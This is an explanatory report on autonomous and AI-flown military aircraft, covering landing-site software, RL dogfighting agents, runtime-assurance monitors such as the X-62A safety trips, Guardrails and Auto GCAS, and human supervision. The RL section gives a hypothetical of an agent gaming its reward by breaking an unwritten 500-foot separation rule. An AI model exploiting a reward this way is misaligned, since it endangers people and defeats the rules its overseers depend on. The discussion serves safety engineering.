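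Their software first divides the ground into cells roughly the size of the landing gear and fits a plane to the points in each. It rejects a cell if there are fewer than 15 points, if their heights vary too much (a standard deviation above 50 centimetres), or if the plane slopes more than 5 degrees or fits badly. This is quick and removes most of the bad ground. The software then sets a three-dimensional model of the helicopter on the measured surface of each remaining cell, facing each of eight directions, and calculates where the skids would touch and how far the aircraft would tilt. This check catches sites such as railway tracks, where a helicopter that landed across the rails would sit level but most of each skid would hang in the air. The software also takes into account the wind, whether the paths in and out are clear, and whether a person could walk from the site to the delivery point.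 It produces a ranked list of sites, each with a heading.

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter, used this system to make eight successful landings at sites it had selected. The method measures only the shape of the ground, so it would accept a dry crust over mud. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot tell whether the ground will bear the helicopter's weight, and they assume that a site with good geometry will.

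The RUC-60 had landed at unprepared sites earlier in 2026, before it assessed more at Tullahoma. Software can rank landing sites and leave the final choice to the pilot. The Army's planner brings the helicopter to a hover 40 metres above the area and displays the candidate spots for the pilot to choose from. If the pilot chooses none, the helicopter waits for a few minutes.

The best public evidence on whether software makes the choices a pilot would comes from test flights in 2017 and 2018. Aurora Flight Sciences had fitted a UH-1, an older military helicopter, with decision software called TALOS. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, compares the software's choices with those of the safety pilot. Under controlled conditions in Virginia, the helicopter made 33 landings and met every requirement of the contract. When a tester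 drove a golf cart into the landing zone, the helicopter broke off its approach and flew to a holding point.

But TALOS stopped searching as soon as it found a spot that met its rules. One spot was too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, and the safety pilot took over and chose better ones. In a Marine Corps exercise in California, TALOS made 46 more landings, and its choices differed more from a pilot's. Marines at a dirt runway had marked the landing spot with sandbags, as they normally do. TALOS classified the sandbags as obstacles and chose somewhere else. It also rejected ground covered in small shrubs and tumbleweed, which a pilot would have expected the rotor's downwash to blow away.

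TALOS was a technology demonstrator with a deliberately wide safety margin, and newer software may well do better. It did land in a full brownout, when dust from the rotor hides the ground from the crew.

### When the order changes

At Tullahoma, operators ordered the RUC-60 to hold position, one of the simplest possible changes to a mission. The software had to stop following its route and work out how to stay where it was. The operators had already made the harder judgment, which was to pause the mission.

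When the destination changes, the Army's planner starts the new route from the nearest point where the helicopter could come to a hover, because a route from its present position might require it to double back. For a mission of about 100 kilometres, the calculation can take several seconds, during which the middle program keeps the helicopter clear of the ground. An operator who wants to cancel the mission but hasn't decided where to go next can give a direction instead of a destination. The helicopter flies that way, still avoiding obstacles, while the operator chooses a new destination.

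The Army's mission-level program makes a new route only when a person asks for one. Airbus has gone further with its uncrewed version of the UH-72. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *How Airbus is using Starlink to control pilotless cargo helicopters* that the aircraft navigated around sudden no-fly zones by itself, in demonstrations where the safety pilot never touched the controls. The software plans the route around a no-fly zone that someone else has to set.

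Much of what Near Earth Autonomy advertises for the RUC-60 is still a design aim, including the 8,000-pound load and flight with no crew and no continuous data link. The company's *Responsive Uncrewed Capability (RUC-60)* also lists keeping clear of other aircraft and flying in poor visibility. Carrying the load takes more than lifting power. A heavy helicopter climbs more slowly, so it has to start climbing sooner to clear a line of trees. Costello and colleagues also noted that TALOS's changing cargo seemed to affect how evenly it touched down.

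### Software that learns to fight

The US Air Force and DARPA have turned to agents trained with machine learning for dogfights, because the situation changes several times a second and the opponent is trying to be unpredictable. A cargo route, by contrast, changes over minutes, and an engineer can write down what makes one route better than another.

Designers usually train an agent by reinforcement learning in a simulator. At each moment the agent receives a state, which is a list of numbers describing the situation, and responds with an action, such as a stick movement. The simulator calculates what happens next and gives the agent a reward, which is a score. At first the actions are close to random. Over many attempts, the training algorithm makes actions that led to higher scores more likely, so the agent learns how to turn without being given instructions. Designers can also divide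 a fight into simpler tasks, train an agent for each, and train another program to choose among those agents.

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) gives a small example. Search, an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, wrote a program in which a simulated F-16 has to fly down a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide. The state includes the distance to the walls in several directions and, in some versions, 16 numbers about the aircraft, such as its speed and roll. The actions are movements of the stick, rudder and throttle. Search first penalised the agent for straying from the centre, then instead rewarded it for passing a series of targets at any distance from the centre.

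None of the agents trained this way reached the end reliably, but a simple controller that Search wrote by hand did. This shows that learning is a poor choice when a few lines of ordinary control code will do. It is weak evidence that learning fails in general, because the work was done by one person in a week, and larger teams have trained agents that flew the X-62A in mock dogfights.

An agent can also earn a reward in ways the designer did not intend. For example, an agent might get 1 point for every second it keeps its nose on an opponent and lose 100 for hitting the ground. Pilots in the same exercise must stay at least 500 feet apart, but the designer forgets to include this rule because it is so familiar. An agent that keeps its distance holds its aim for 20 seconds and scores 20, while one that closes to within 100 feet holds its aim for 30 seconds and scores 30. Training favours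 the second agent, although any instructor would stop the fight because it broke the 500-foot rule.

The designer could add a penalty for coming too close. With a 5-point penalty, the dangerous agent still wins, 25 to 20, but with a 50-point penalty it scores −20 and training steers it away from flying that close. The agent still benefits from breaking the rule whenever it gains more points than the penalty takes away, so the designer has to guess in advance how much it could gain. A pilot does not normally treat the 500-foot rule as something to trade for a better shot.

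Moving an agent to a real jet adds further problems. Teams in DARPA's dogfighting programme worked through simulation in software and then with hardware before they flew. This can take years, though one team trained and flew a new type of agent within six months. In flight, the agent meets conditions that the simulator left out or got wrong. One way to prepare it is to vary the simulation, as Search did by starting the aircraft at random positions in the tunnel.

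An agent in combat may also have worse information than the X-62A's agents had. Search notes that those agents received data about the opponent from the opponent itself, in fewer than 100 values. An enemy will not send its position, and the agent would have to rely on radar, which can misjudge range and speed, and on infrared sensors, which can lose an aircraft against the sky. VENOM is meant to use data from such sensors, so success on the X-62A leaves much of the problem of tracking an opponent unsolved.

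### Predictability, explanation and the unforeseen

Near Earth calls Captain "deterministic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A learned agent can be deterministic too, if its designers stop changing it after training and do not let it pick actions at random. Being able to predict what the aircraft will do matters more to a supervisor than determinism.

Software that plans its route is usually easier to predict, because it can display the plan. The Army's planner draws its route on a moving map, so the pilot can see a turn minutes before it happens. Even so, Goerzen and colleagues found that small differences in timing changed the path from one flight to the next. A dogfighting agent like those described above outputs only its next control movement. After watching many fights, its supervisor can predict its general style of flying, but perhaps not its next turn.

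Choices made by written rules are also easier to explain than those of a learned agent. TALOS produced a map of each landing zone that marked objects in red, areas too close to an object in orange, and ground that was too steep or rough in blue or purple. A supervisor who disagreed could see which rule had excluded a site. The map could not show that a red patch was a sandbag someone had put there on purpose, because TALOS had no category for that. For a learned agent, engineers can record the state and the action, but the link between them is a large set of numbers that no one wrote. If a separate program chooses among simpler tasks, the supervisor can at least see which task is active. Search also suggests that agents trained to copy human pilots may be easier to interpret.

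Planned software often stops when it meets conditions its designers did not foresee. If the Army's middle program could not find a way to a waypoint, it could bring the helicopter to a hover and send the operator an error message. That is a good response as long as an operator is there to read the message and the helicopter is not under fire. Planned software can also keep running normally but produce the wrong result, as it did when the misconfigured planner sought high ground. In another of Search's simulations, the aircraft used A* to plot a course around enemy missiles. When its list of missile sites was out of date and its sensors did not find the new sites in time, it flew within range of the new missiles.

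A learned agent will produce a stick movement for any state, even one unlike anything in its training, and nothing in the basic method makes it stop or report that the situation is new. Testing can only partly make up for this. Search points out that an 80 or 90 percent success rate may be fine for recognising images, while Air Force test guidance treats a risk as negligible only at about one in 10 million. These limits are a large part of the case for runtime assurance, in which a separate, trusted monitor can overrule the agent.

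### Judgments that are hard to write down

Some of a crew's decisions, such as turning back in bad weather, are hard to express as a risk map or a reward. Software can measure the wind, as TALOS did continuously on approach. Goerzen and colleagues say their planner could include a weather map as another risk if one were available, but the planner they flew did not have one. Even with one, it would find the least risky route to the destination but would not determine whether the cargo was worth the trip. At Tullahoma the operators decided when to launch, and they or the two pilots aboard could have ended a flight. Near Earth's plan to fly in poor visibility makes this judgment more important, because a helicopter that can fly in cloud still needs a limit beyond which it should not continue.

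People near a landing area are another difficulty, because the lidar detects them only as shapes to avoid. TALOS could break off an approach when a golf cart drove in, but it could not tell a driver who had entered the landing zone by mistake from one who had come to collect the supplies. A pilot would treat the two differently. On the Army's Black Hawk, the pilot handles this by choosing the landing point, at least until the final descent. In the TALOS flights, the safety pilot handled it by taking over. A helicopter with nobody aboard and no working link would have to rely on clearance distances that an engineer had set, so it would respond to a crowd running towards it much as it would to a clump of bushes until someone came too close.

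Software can easily abandon a landing. TALOS monitored its site all the way down and had an escape route ready. Whether to then try again, use another field or abandon the delivery and take the cargo home depends on how badly the people below need it. During the California exercise, TALOS had to deliver water to Marines in the desert, but bushes at the place the Marines had chosen left it without a site that met its rules. The safety pilot judged that the helicopter would fit, switched the software off and landed. Costello and colleagues later showed the results to senior naval officers whose job includes deciding when a pilot is ready to command a helicopter. The officers all agreed that TALOS was not ready to make such decisions.

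Near Earth lists "contingency management" among the RUC-60's functions, which suggests that Captain will handle some of these cases itself. The company's product page does not give the rules for doing so. Until Near Earth or the Army publishes them, it will be unclear who decides how many attempts to make for a load of water, and when they decide it.

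## Limits, overrides and the return of control

A mission manager or a learned agent rarely has final control of a converted aircraft, because a safety pilot, and often a second piece of software, can switch it off. The simplest arrangement is a disengage switch, which the pilot uses to take over after deciding that the software has gone wrong. The pilot must notice the problem in time, which is hard for someone who has only been watching.

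A safety trip automatically returns control to the pilot by disengaging the experimental controller when the aircraft approaches a preset limit. An automatic recovery system takes control from the pilot, flies the aircraft out of danger, and then gives control back. Blending avoids a sudden transfer by mixing the pilot's command with a safe one, which gets more weight as the aircraft nears a limit.

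### Checking the aircraft instead of the software

Trips, recoveries and blending are all forms of runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller that carries out the mission and a simpler mechanism used only for safety. The mechanism passes commands through unchanged while the aircraft is safe, and modifies or replaces them near a limit. It works the same way however the primary controller produces its commands, so that controller can be a pilot, a hand-written program or a neural network. Engineers can also replace the primary controller without verifying the safety mechanism again.

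Testing alone could take too long to prove a learned agent safe. Commercial aviation classes a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that traditional methods might need hundreds of billions of hours of testing to show an autonomous control system is safe. A monitor that enforces a short list of limits is much easier to analyse, but the 2021 tutorial warns that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the primary controller and cannot make up for having none.

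Deciding when to step in is the difficult part, because an aircraft can be within a limit now and still be certain to break it. Suppose two jets must stay at least 30 metres apart. If they are 31 metres apart and closing fast, they are within the limit, but no turn or climb will keep them there. Engineers therefore work with a safe set, which contains only the situations from which the aircraft can still avoid breaking a limit.

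The edge of the safe set is easy to calculate for a vehicle that can brake. If it can slow down at a rate a, its highest safe speed at a distance d from an obstacle is √(2ad). A helicopter flying at 100 knots (51 m/s) that can slow down at an assumed 2.5 m/s² has to start braking at least 520 metres away.

The aircraft also needs a safe state to fall back on. A helicopter can stop and hover until it runs short of fuel, but a jet has to keep moving, so its designers might have it circle clear of the ground and other traffic. This makes runtime assurance simpler in one respect for a converted Black Hawk than for a converted F-16, although hovering may be unsafe under fire.

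### The X-62A's safety trips

The Air Force Test Pilot School had used the X-62A to test new flight control schemes for more than two decades before it put machine learning aboard in 2022. It upgraded the jet's computers for this but left the core system of safety trips unchanged. According to The Air Current, that system was first proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits.

When the aircraft approaches one of its limits, the trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. The jet then handles like an ordinary F-16. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, has experienced this as a safety pilot and calls it "disconcerting". For a moment, he said, "things still look like they're going bad", and then they slowly improve. A pilot who didn't expect that delay might grab the controls during a recovery that was working.

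A system this old could restrain learned agents because it monitors the aircraft rather than the program flying it. Too much g is dangerous whether a neural network or badly tuned conventional software commands it. The engineers who designed the trips also knew that the school would use the jet to test experimental controllers and that some would perform badly, so they never had to assume that the controller was competent.

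The trips also leave the safety pilot room to recover. Hobbs and colleagues explain in the 2022 study that the X-62A confines experiments to a smaller envelope, or range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres, than the F-16's own. An agent that reaches the edge of this envelope is therefore still flying in a way the jet can tolerate. There is also always a trusted system to go back to, because the experimental system runs alongside the original flight control computer and does not replace it, as Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* reports.

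Gray called the learned agents "completely unproven robots", but also said the school had rated every one of these test flights "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. Both can be true if the trips and the safety pilot are good enough, because the rating covers the agent, the trips and the pilot together. It would not apply to the same agent in a jet without those safeguards.

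Avoiding other aircraft is harder than keeping the jet within its own limits. In an earlier X-62A project, Have Raider, conventional software flew the jet into formation with another aircraft. The jet carried an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions, but the team set the system only to record when it would have acted. The safety pilot was responsible for avoiding the other aircraft.

Hobbs and colleagues proposed giving more of that job to software in a hypothetical test called Have Leash. A learned agent would join formation with a crewed jet, and a filter would adjust the agent's commands to prevent collisions and keep it inside the test area. The safety trips would back up the filter, and a safety pilot would back up both. If an unexpected aircraft came close, the pilot would take control until it had gone. The plan also ruled out flights at night or in bad weather, so people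 would have made some of the most important safety decisions before the agent was switched on.

Safety trips have two disadvantages for conversions in general. They stop autonomous operation, which is a nuisance in testing and could be much worse in combat. They also require someone to take over. A Black Hawk with nobody aboard would therefore need a second program that could at least bring it to a hover if a trip disengaged the first.

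### Guardrails: sharing control near a limit

Guardrails is meant to let an aircraft operate right up to a limit without abruptly handing over control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its flight tests on the X-62A. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that turns this kind of research into products, so he has an interest in the method's success, but the paper reports in some detail where the system performed less well.

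The method first assigns each limit a number that is positive while the aircraft is within that limit. For an altitude floor, the number is the aircraft's height minus the height of the floor. If there are several limits, the software uses the smallest number. It also needs a backup manoeuvre, which on the X-62A was a level 180-degree turn, left or right, whichever was shorter. The turn takes the jet away from a geofence, a map boundary it must not cross, and staying level keeps it between the altitude floor and ceiling.

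During the flight, the software repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take if it began the backup turn at that moment. It follows this path for a set time and finds the smallest margin, h, along it. If h is zero or more and the turn is complete by the end of the prediction, the jet is in the safe set, because it has at least one escape path that breaks no limit.

The software then combines two commands:

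k = (1 − λ)k_d + λk_b

λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

Here k_d is the command the pilot or agent wants, k_b is the command for the backup turn, and k is the command the aircraft receives. The number λ is the backup's share of k. Far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has practically full control. At the edge of the safe set, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the backup takes over completely. The designers choose β, which determines how close the aircraft gets before the software intervenes noticeably.

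For illustration, if β = 1 and h = 1, then λ = exp(−1), or about 0.37. The pilot asks for 4 g, and the backup is a level turn at 30 degrees of bank, which takes 1/cos 30°, or 1.155 g. The aircraft receives 0.63 × 4 + 0.37 × 1.155, or about 2.95 g. If the margin h were three times as large, λ would be only 0.05 and the pilot would get 3.86 g. With no margin left, the pilot would get 1.155 g regardless of how much he or she asked for.

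The monitor has to predict the jet's path a long way ahead because fast jets turn in large circles. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 km. A jet flying straight at a geofence must therefore start its turn at least that far away, about 12 seconds before it would reach the fence. If it needs two seconds to roll into the turn, it has to start up to 400 metres sooner. At 30 degrees of bank the radius is about 7 km, and doubling the speed quadruples either radius.

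A drawback of blending is that λ depends on the aircraft's position and motion but not on the pilot's command. Close to the fence, the software therefore dilutes a sensible command to turn away as well as a reckless one to turn towards it. An alternative is to search for the permitted command closest to the one the pilot wants, which leaves safe commands unchanged. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulated a filter of this type in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. Their version did not account for the controls' physical limits, and the usual ways of adding those limits would have invalidated its mathematical guarantee. Guardrails builds the limits into the backup turn and needs less computing, which helps to explain why its designers accepted the cruder method of blending.

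### Pilots against the Guardrails

Singletary and colleagues tested the system with the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, completing 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot, rather than an AI agent, supplied the commands throughout, and in many of the tests the pilot's job was to try to break the limits.

The simplest test restricted the jet to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled the stick hard enough to command much more than 4 g. The software capped the command at 4 g, but the jet overshot by a fraction of a g. Guardrails enforces this limit by clamping the command, without using its predicted turn. This assumes that the jet will respond smoothly and never exceed the commanded g, but a real F-16 responds in a more complicated way. The designers could have avoided the overshoot by setting the clamp a little below the true limit.

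For the altitude tests, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The jet stayed between them while the pilot pushed toward each in turn, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly, which suggests that the dilution of sensible commands was not a serious problem here. However, the jet bobbed gently near the floor as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A more forceful backup would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep enough authority near the limit. The software also began to intervene rather far above the floor, which wasted some of the permitted airspace.

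The geofence tests were more demanding. On one flight the pilot flew straight at the fence, and Guardrails banked the jet until it flew alongside. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll into the forbidden area, but the software, which by then had almost complete control, prevented it. In a later test that combined a fence, a floor and the g limit, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle takes nearly 3.9 g, just under the limit of 4 g. The pilot broke away, then turned hard back towards the fence with the nose dropping, but again failed to cross it. Another test ended when the pilot took over from Guardrails.

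These results are good evidence that the method works on a real jet against a pilot who is trying to defeat it, but weaker evidence that it works with learned agents. In theory, the guarantee holds for almost any source of commands. However, an agent could reverse its commands many times a second, faster than a pilot can move the stick, and the bobbing near the floor shows that the behaviour at a limit depends partly on what the primary controller does there.

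The guarantee also covers only a simplified model of the aircraft, which treats the jet as a point mass with no size or shape and ignores wind. At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, a quarter turn takes about 18 seconds. In that time, a steady wind of 20 metres a second towards the fence would push the jet about 370 metres further than the model predicted. A designer can widen the margin to compensate, but someone has to decide how strong a wind to allow for. Singletary and colleagues cite earlier work in which equally simple models kept drones and walking robots safe, which is encouraging but does not show how large the margin for a fighter should be.

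### When the aircraft overrules the pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. At the third call the jet rolled upright and pulled out of the dive by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the incident in their 2021 tutorial as an example of runtime assurance in which the unreliable primary controller was a person.

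The software was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. It combines the jet's position and performance with a stored terrain map and continuously predicts the path the jet would take in a recovery. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It holds the manoeuvre until the jet will clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. Engineers call this intervention latched because it continues until a set condition ends it. The student in Arizona woke up during the recovery and pulled harder, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

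The company credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch said it had saved at least that many when announcing in early December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will also fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

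Counts of saves can differ because each one depends on a judgment that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* found that for the F-22, which has its own version of the system, Lockheed Martin counted one save and the Air Force Safety Center counted three. The totals also leave out cases where the system acted unnecessarily or failed to act. Still, according to US Air Force statistics cited by Lockheed Martin, flying an undamaged jet into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, so even the lower counts represent progress against the main cause.

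The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", in which the jet pulled away from ground it was never going to hit, would probably make pilots do so. A system that acted earlier would in theory prevent a few more crashes, but it might also cause more false fly-ups and lead pilots to turn it off.

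Engineers call an unnecessary or premature intervention a nuisance activation. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) notes a consensus that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive", but designers still have to turn that into a number. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles and bank angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An activation with less time left than that does not count as a nuisance. In a dive that loses 150 metres every second, for example, the system would have to activate no more than 225 metres above the height at which that last recovery must begin.

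The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, start one manually, or select a mode with smaller safety buffers for flying very low. The system does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling. It must not act if a part it depends on has failed, because a broken navigation unit might make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

Auto GCAS suggests, contrary to a common assumption, that an automated aircraft is not always safer if a human can overrule it. An override was useless to the student in Arizona. It could endanger a disoriented pilot, who might believe the jet is climbing and cancel the recovery that would have saved it. The software can still determine which way is up, provided its instruments are working.

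The override is still worth keeping because the terrain map may be wrong, or the pilot may know of something the system does not account for, such as another jet directly above. The compromise works because the system activates late. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so its activation is a sign that the pilot may be in trouble. In that last second and a half, the software's estimate of the ground's position is more likely to be right than the pilot's. This argument is weaker for a pilot who is flying low on purpose, which is why the mode with smaller buffers exists.

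Very little of this supports giving software the final say in general. Auto GCAS has one narrow task, avoiding an obstacle that does not move, and it uses a single manoeuvre that every F-16 pilot already knows. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity was a large part of why pilots accepted the system. Avoiding other aircraft is more complicated, and the related system for mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres. Auto GCAS also leaves some choices to the pilot. In an uncrewed conversion, someone else would have to set the buffer sizes before take-off or over a data link, and nobody aboard could cancel a false fly-up.

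### Limits that software can and cannot enforce

A monitor can enforce a limit only if its instruments can measure the quantity and someone has supplied the number. The limits can omit even some physical dangers. In several Guardrails tests, the X-62A lost speed rapidly while the software was correctly protecting it from the fence and the floor. The software neither limited nor controlled speed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. They noticed the gap because pilots were aboard and engineers studied the data afterwards.

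The purpose of a flight is much harder to turn into a limit. An agent flying an F-16 could hold 3.5 g at 20,000 feet, well inside its geofence, while lining up a shot at a friendly aircraft. Guardrails would leave the agent in control because it had not exceeded any limit. A converted Black Hawk could likewise keep a safe height and land gently on level ground to deliver ammunition to a village the enemy had captured that morning.

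Commanders can turn a few of these judgments into boundaries. For example, they could draw a geofence around a hospital, and a system like Guardrails would keep the aircraft out. But someone would first have to identify the hospital correctly, because the software would enforce a fence around the wrong building just as strictly.

Sometimes the right decision is to break a limit. A pilot may dive through an altitude floor to avoid a missile, or exceed a g limit to avoid another aircraft, and accept some damage to the jet. Guardrails did not yet include avoiding other aircraft, so it could not have compared the risk of a collision with the risk of exceeding a limit. A more complete system could follow a ranking that puts avoiding collisions first, then altitude floors, then g limits. Engineers would have to choose that order before the flight, and a safety pilot who disagreed with it could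 switch the system off. With nobody aboard, the aircraft would follow the ranking unless a remote operator noticed the problem and had a working link.

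## The pilot as monitor

A pilot who stays aboard a converted aircraft has to watch the software fly, judge whether its behaviour is acceptable, and take over if it isn't. In a VENOM F-16 one person does all of this, because the F-16C has a single seat. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), the pilot's job is to monitor the AI agents and make sure the flight meets its test objectives. Svan reported in Stars and Stripes that the AI did most of the flying after the pilot took off.

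### Test duties and combat duties

Much of this job exists only because the flights are tests. VENOM pilots also comment on the agents during modelling and simulation and after each flight, according to AVweb's *F-16s Begin Autonomous Flight Trials For U.S. Air Force VENOM Program*. So a pilot who sees an agent begin a hard turn has probably watched it, or an earlier version, make similar turns in a simulator. The X-62A's safety pilots worked from a test plan and had the safety trips as a backup.

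A pilot in an operational squadron would know the software less well than a test pilot does and would have more to do. Military leaders already describe the F-35's pilot as more of a team captain than a traditional pilot, according to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019). DARPA (2026) expects the VENOM flights to lead to pilots who command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Watching the software fly is a test pilot's main task, but it would be one of several for these pilots. A successful test with an expert watching closely is therefore weak evidence that a busy squadron pilot would catch the software's mistakes.

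### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why people struggle to supervise automated systems. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, which usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over may require more skill than ordinary work, because something unusual has often gone wrong, yet automation has removed the practice that maintains that skill. The operator also needs a detailed picture of what the system is doing, which normally comes from controlling it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

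She drew on earlier research into vigilance. Norman Mackworth, working for the Royal Air Force, asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second, and to report its occasional two-step jumps. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he found that they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. This matters more on a long cargo flight than in a dogfight, which is short and far from dull. The RUC-60's safety pilots never had to intervene at Tullahoma, which reflects well on the software but also makes it hard to stay alert.

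People can also lose track of the situation even when alert. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave volunteers a navigation task with a computer adviser that later failed. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), they reported that people who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well, and took longer to decide after the failure, than people who had made part of the decision themselves.

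Mode confusion occurs when the pilot is wrong about what the automation is currently set to do. Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator for *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994). Most could use the flight computer in ordinary conditions, but in unusual or urgent ones they had trouble keeping track of its mode and predicting what it would do next. A VENOM pilot who had stopped one of several algorithms could wrongly believe that the jet was back under manual control.

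A pilot overtrusts software by relying on it in a situation the pilot would handle better, and undertrusts it by taking over when the software would have done better. Asking pilots how much they trust a system may not reveal either problem. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory gave 17 active-duty military aviators four trials of a simulated multitasking job and found that their stated trust did not reliably predict how much they used the automation. The sample was small, but the result is a reason for caution about surveys of trust. One such survey, described in slides from the National Academies, studied about 500 F-16 pilots' trust in the automatic ground collision avoidance system between 2015 and 2018.

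Experienced pilots can also keep trusting a system after it has made mistakes. In a simulation described in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, fighter pilots watched four drones for errors. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust. That could be overtrust, or the pilots may have sensibly blamed only that drone.

Evidence suggests that hand-flying skills fade less than Bainbridge's argument implies. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, reports a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble working out where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising failed instruments, which are the skills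 a monitor most needs. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to keep these skills better.

### How long a takeover takes

During the X-62A's mock dogfights, human pilots came within 2,000 feet of it at about 1,200 miles per hour, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI agents go nose-to-nose with human pilots in real-world dogfight*. If that was the jets' closing speed, as seems likely, a 2,000-foot gap would close in about 1.1 seconds.

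Most published takeover times come from studies of cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 of these studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Fighter pilots train for fast decisions and would probably respond faster than the average driver. But the drivers usually had an alarm to prompt them, whereas a pilot may have to notice unaided that an agent is flying badly.

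FAA guidance on avoiding collisions allows 12.5 seconds, much longer than 2.7. This includes 5 seconds to realise that another aircraft is on a collision course, 4 to decide what to do, 0.4 to move the controls and 2 for the aircraft to respond. These are planning figures for pilots in general, and a fighter responds faster than most aircraft. Still, at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, the gap between two aircraft would shrink by 22,000 feet, or more than four miles, in 12.5 seconds, and by about 4,750 feet in 2.7 seconds.

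Even a pilot who had already decided to take over could do little in the last 2,000 feet. If moving the stick took 0.4 seconds, about 0.74 seconds would remain for the jet to respond. A jet that immediately pulled an extra 4 g would move ½ × 39 × 0.74², or about 11 metres, from its previous path, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. A real jet would move less because g takes time to build up.

Two human pilots in a dogfight have the same 1.1 seconds, but each chose a path several seconds earlier and knows which side they intend to pass on. A pilot monitoring an agent can see only what it has done so far, unless a display shows what it plans to do. The pilot can therefore prevent mistakes that take several seconds to develop, such as setting up a head-on pass with too little room or drifting towards the edge of the test area. The pilot can also stop an exercise because the agent has been getting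 more aggressive from one fight to the next. No monitor can prevent a sudden turn into the other aircraft in the last second, so protection against it has to come from separation rules, the agent's training and automatic limits. Breaking Defense, citing a DARPA video, reported the agency's claim that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. If that is right, its pilots did not have to deal with such a turn.

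A Black Hawk flying towards a hill at 100 knots takes nearly 12 seconds to cover 2,000 feet. That gives its safety pilot a realistic chance of catching a mistake, but only if the pilot is watching.

### Measuring trust in a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which put learned agents on the X-62A, also studied whether pilots would trust them. Dan Javorsek, an Air Force colonel who had earlier managed ACE, outlined a method in a briefing to the FAA, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022). Researchers have the pilot command a mission while watching a semi-automated dogfight, and track the pilot's eyes with equipment on the helmet. A pilot who doesn't trust the agent will keep checking the fight, which leaves less time for the mission.

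For some of these flights, the University of Iowa used an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer with sensors that recorded the pilot's physical responses. The software produced steering commands and a safety pilot in the cockpit carried them out, according to *Automating Flight Control*, a trade article. This let the person whose trust the researchers were measuring feel real manoeuvres without the risk of an unproven program moving the controls.

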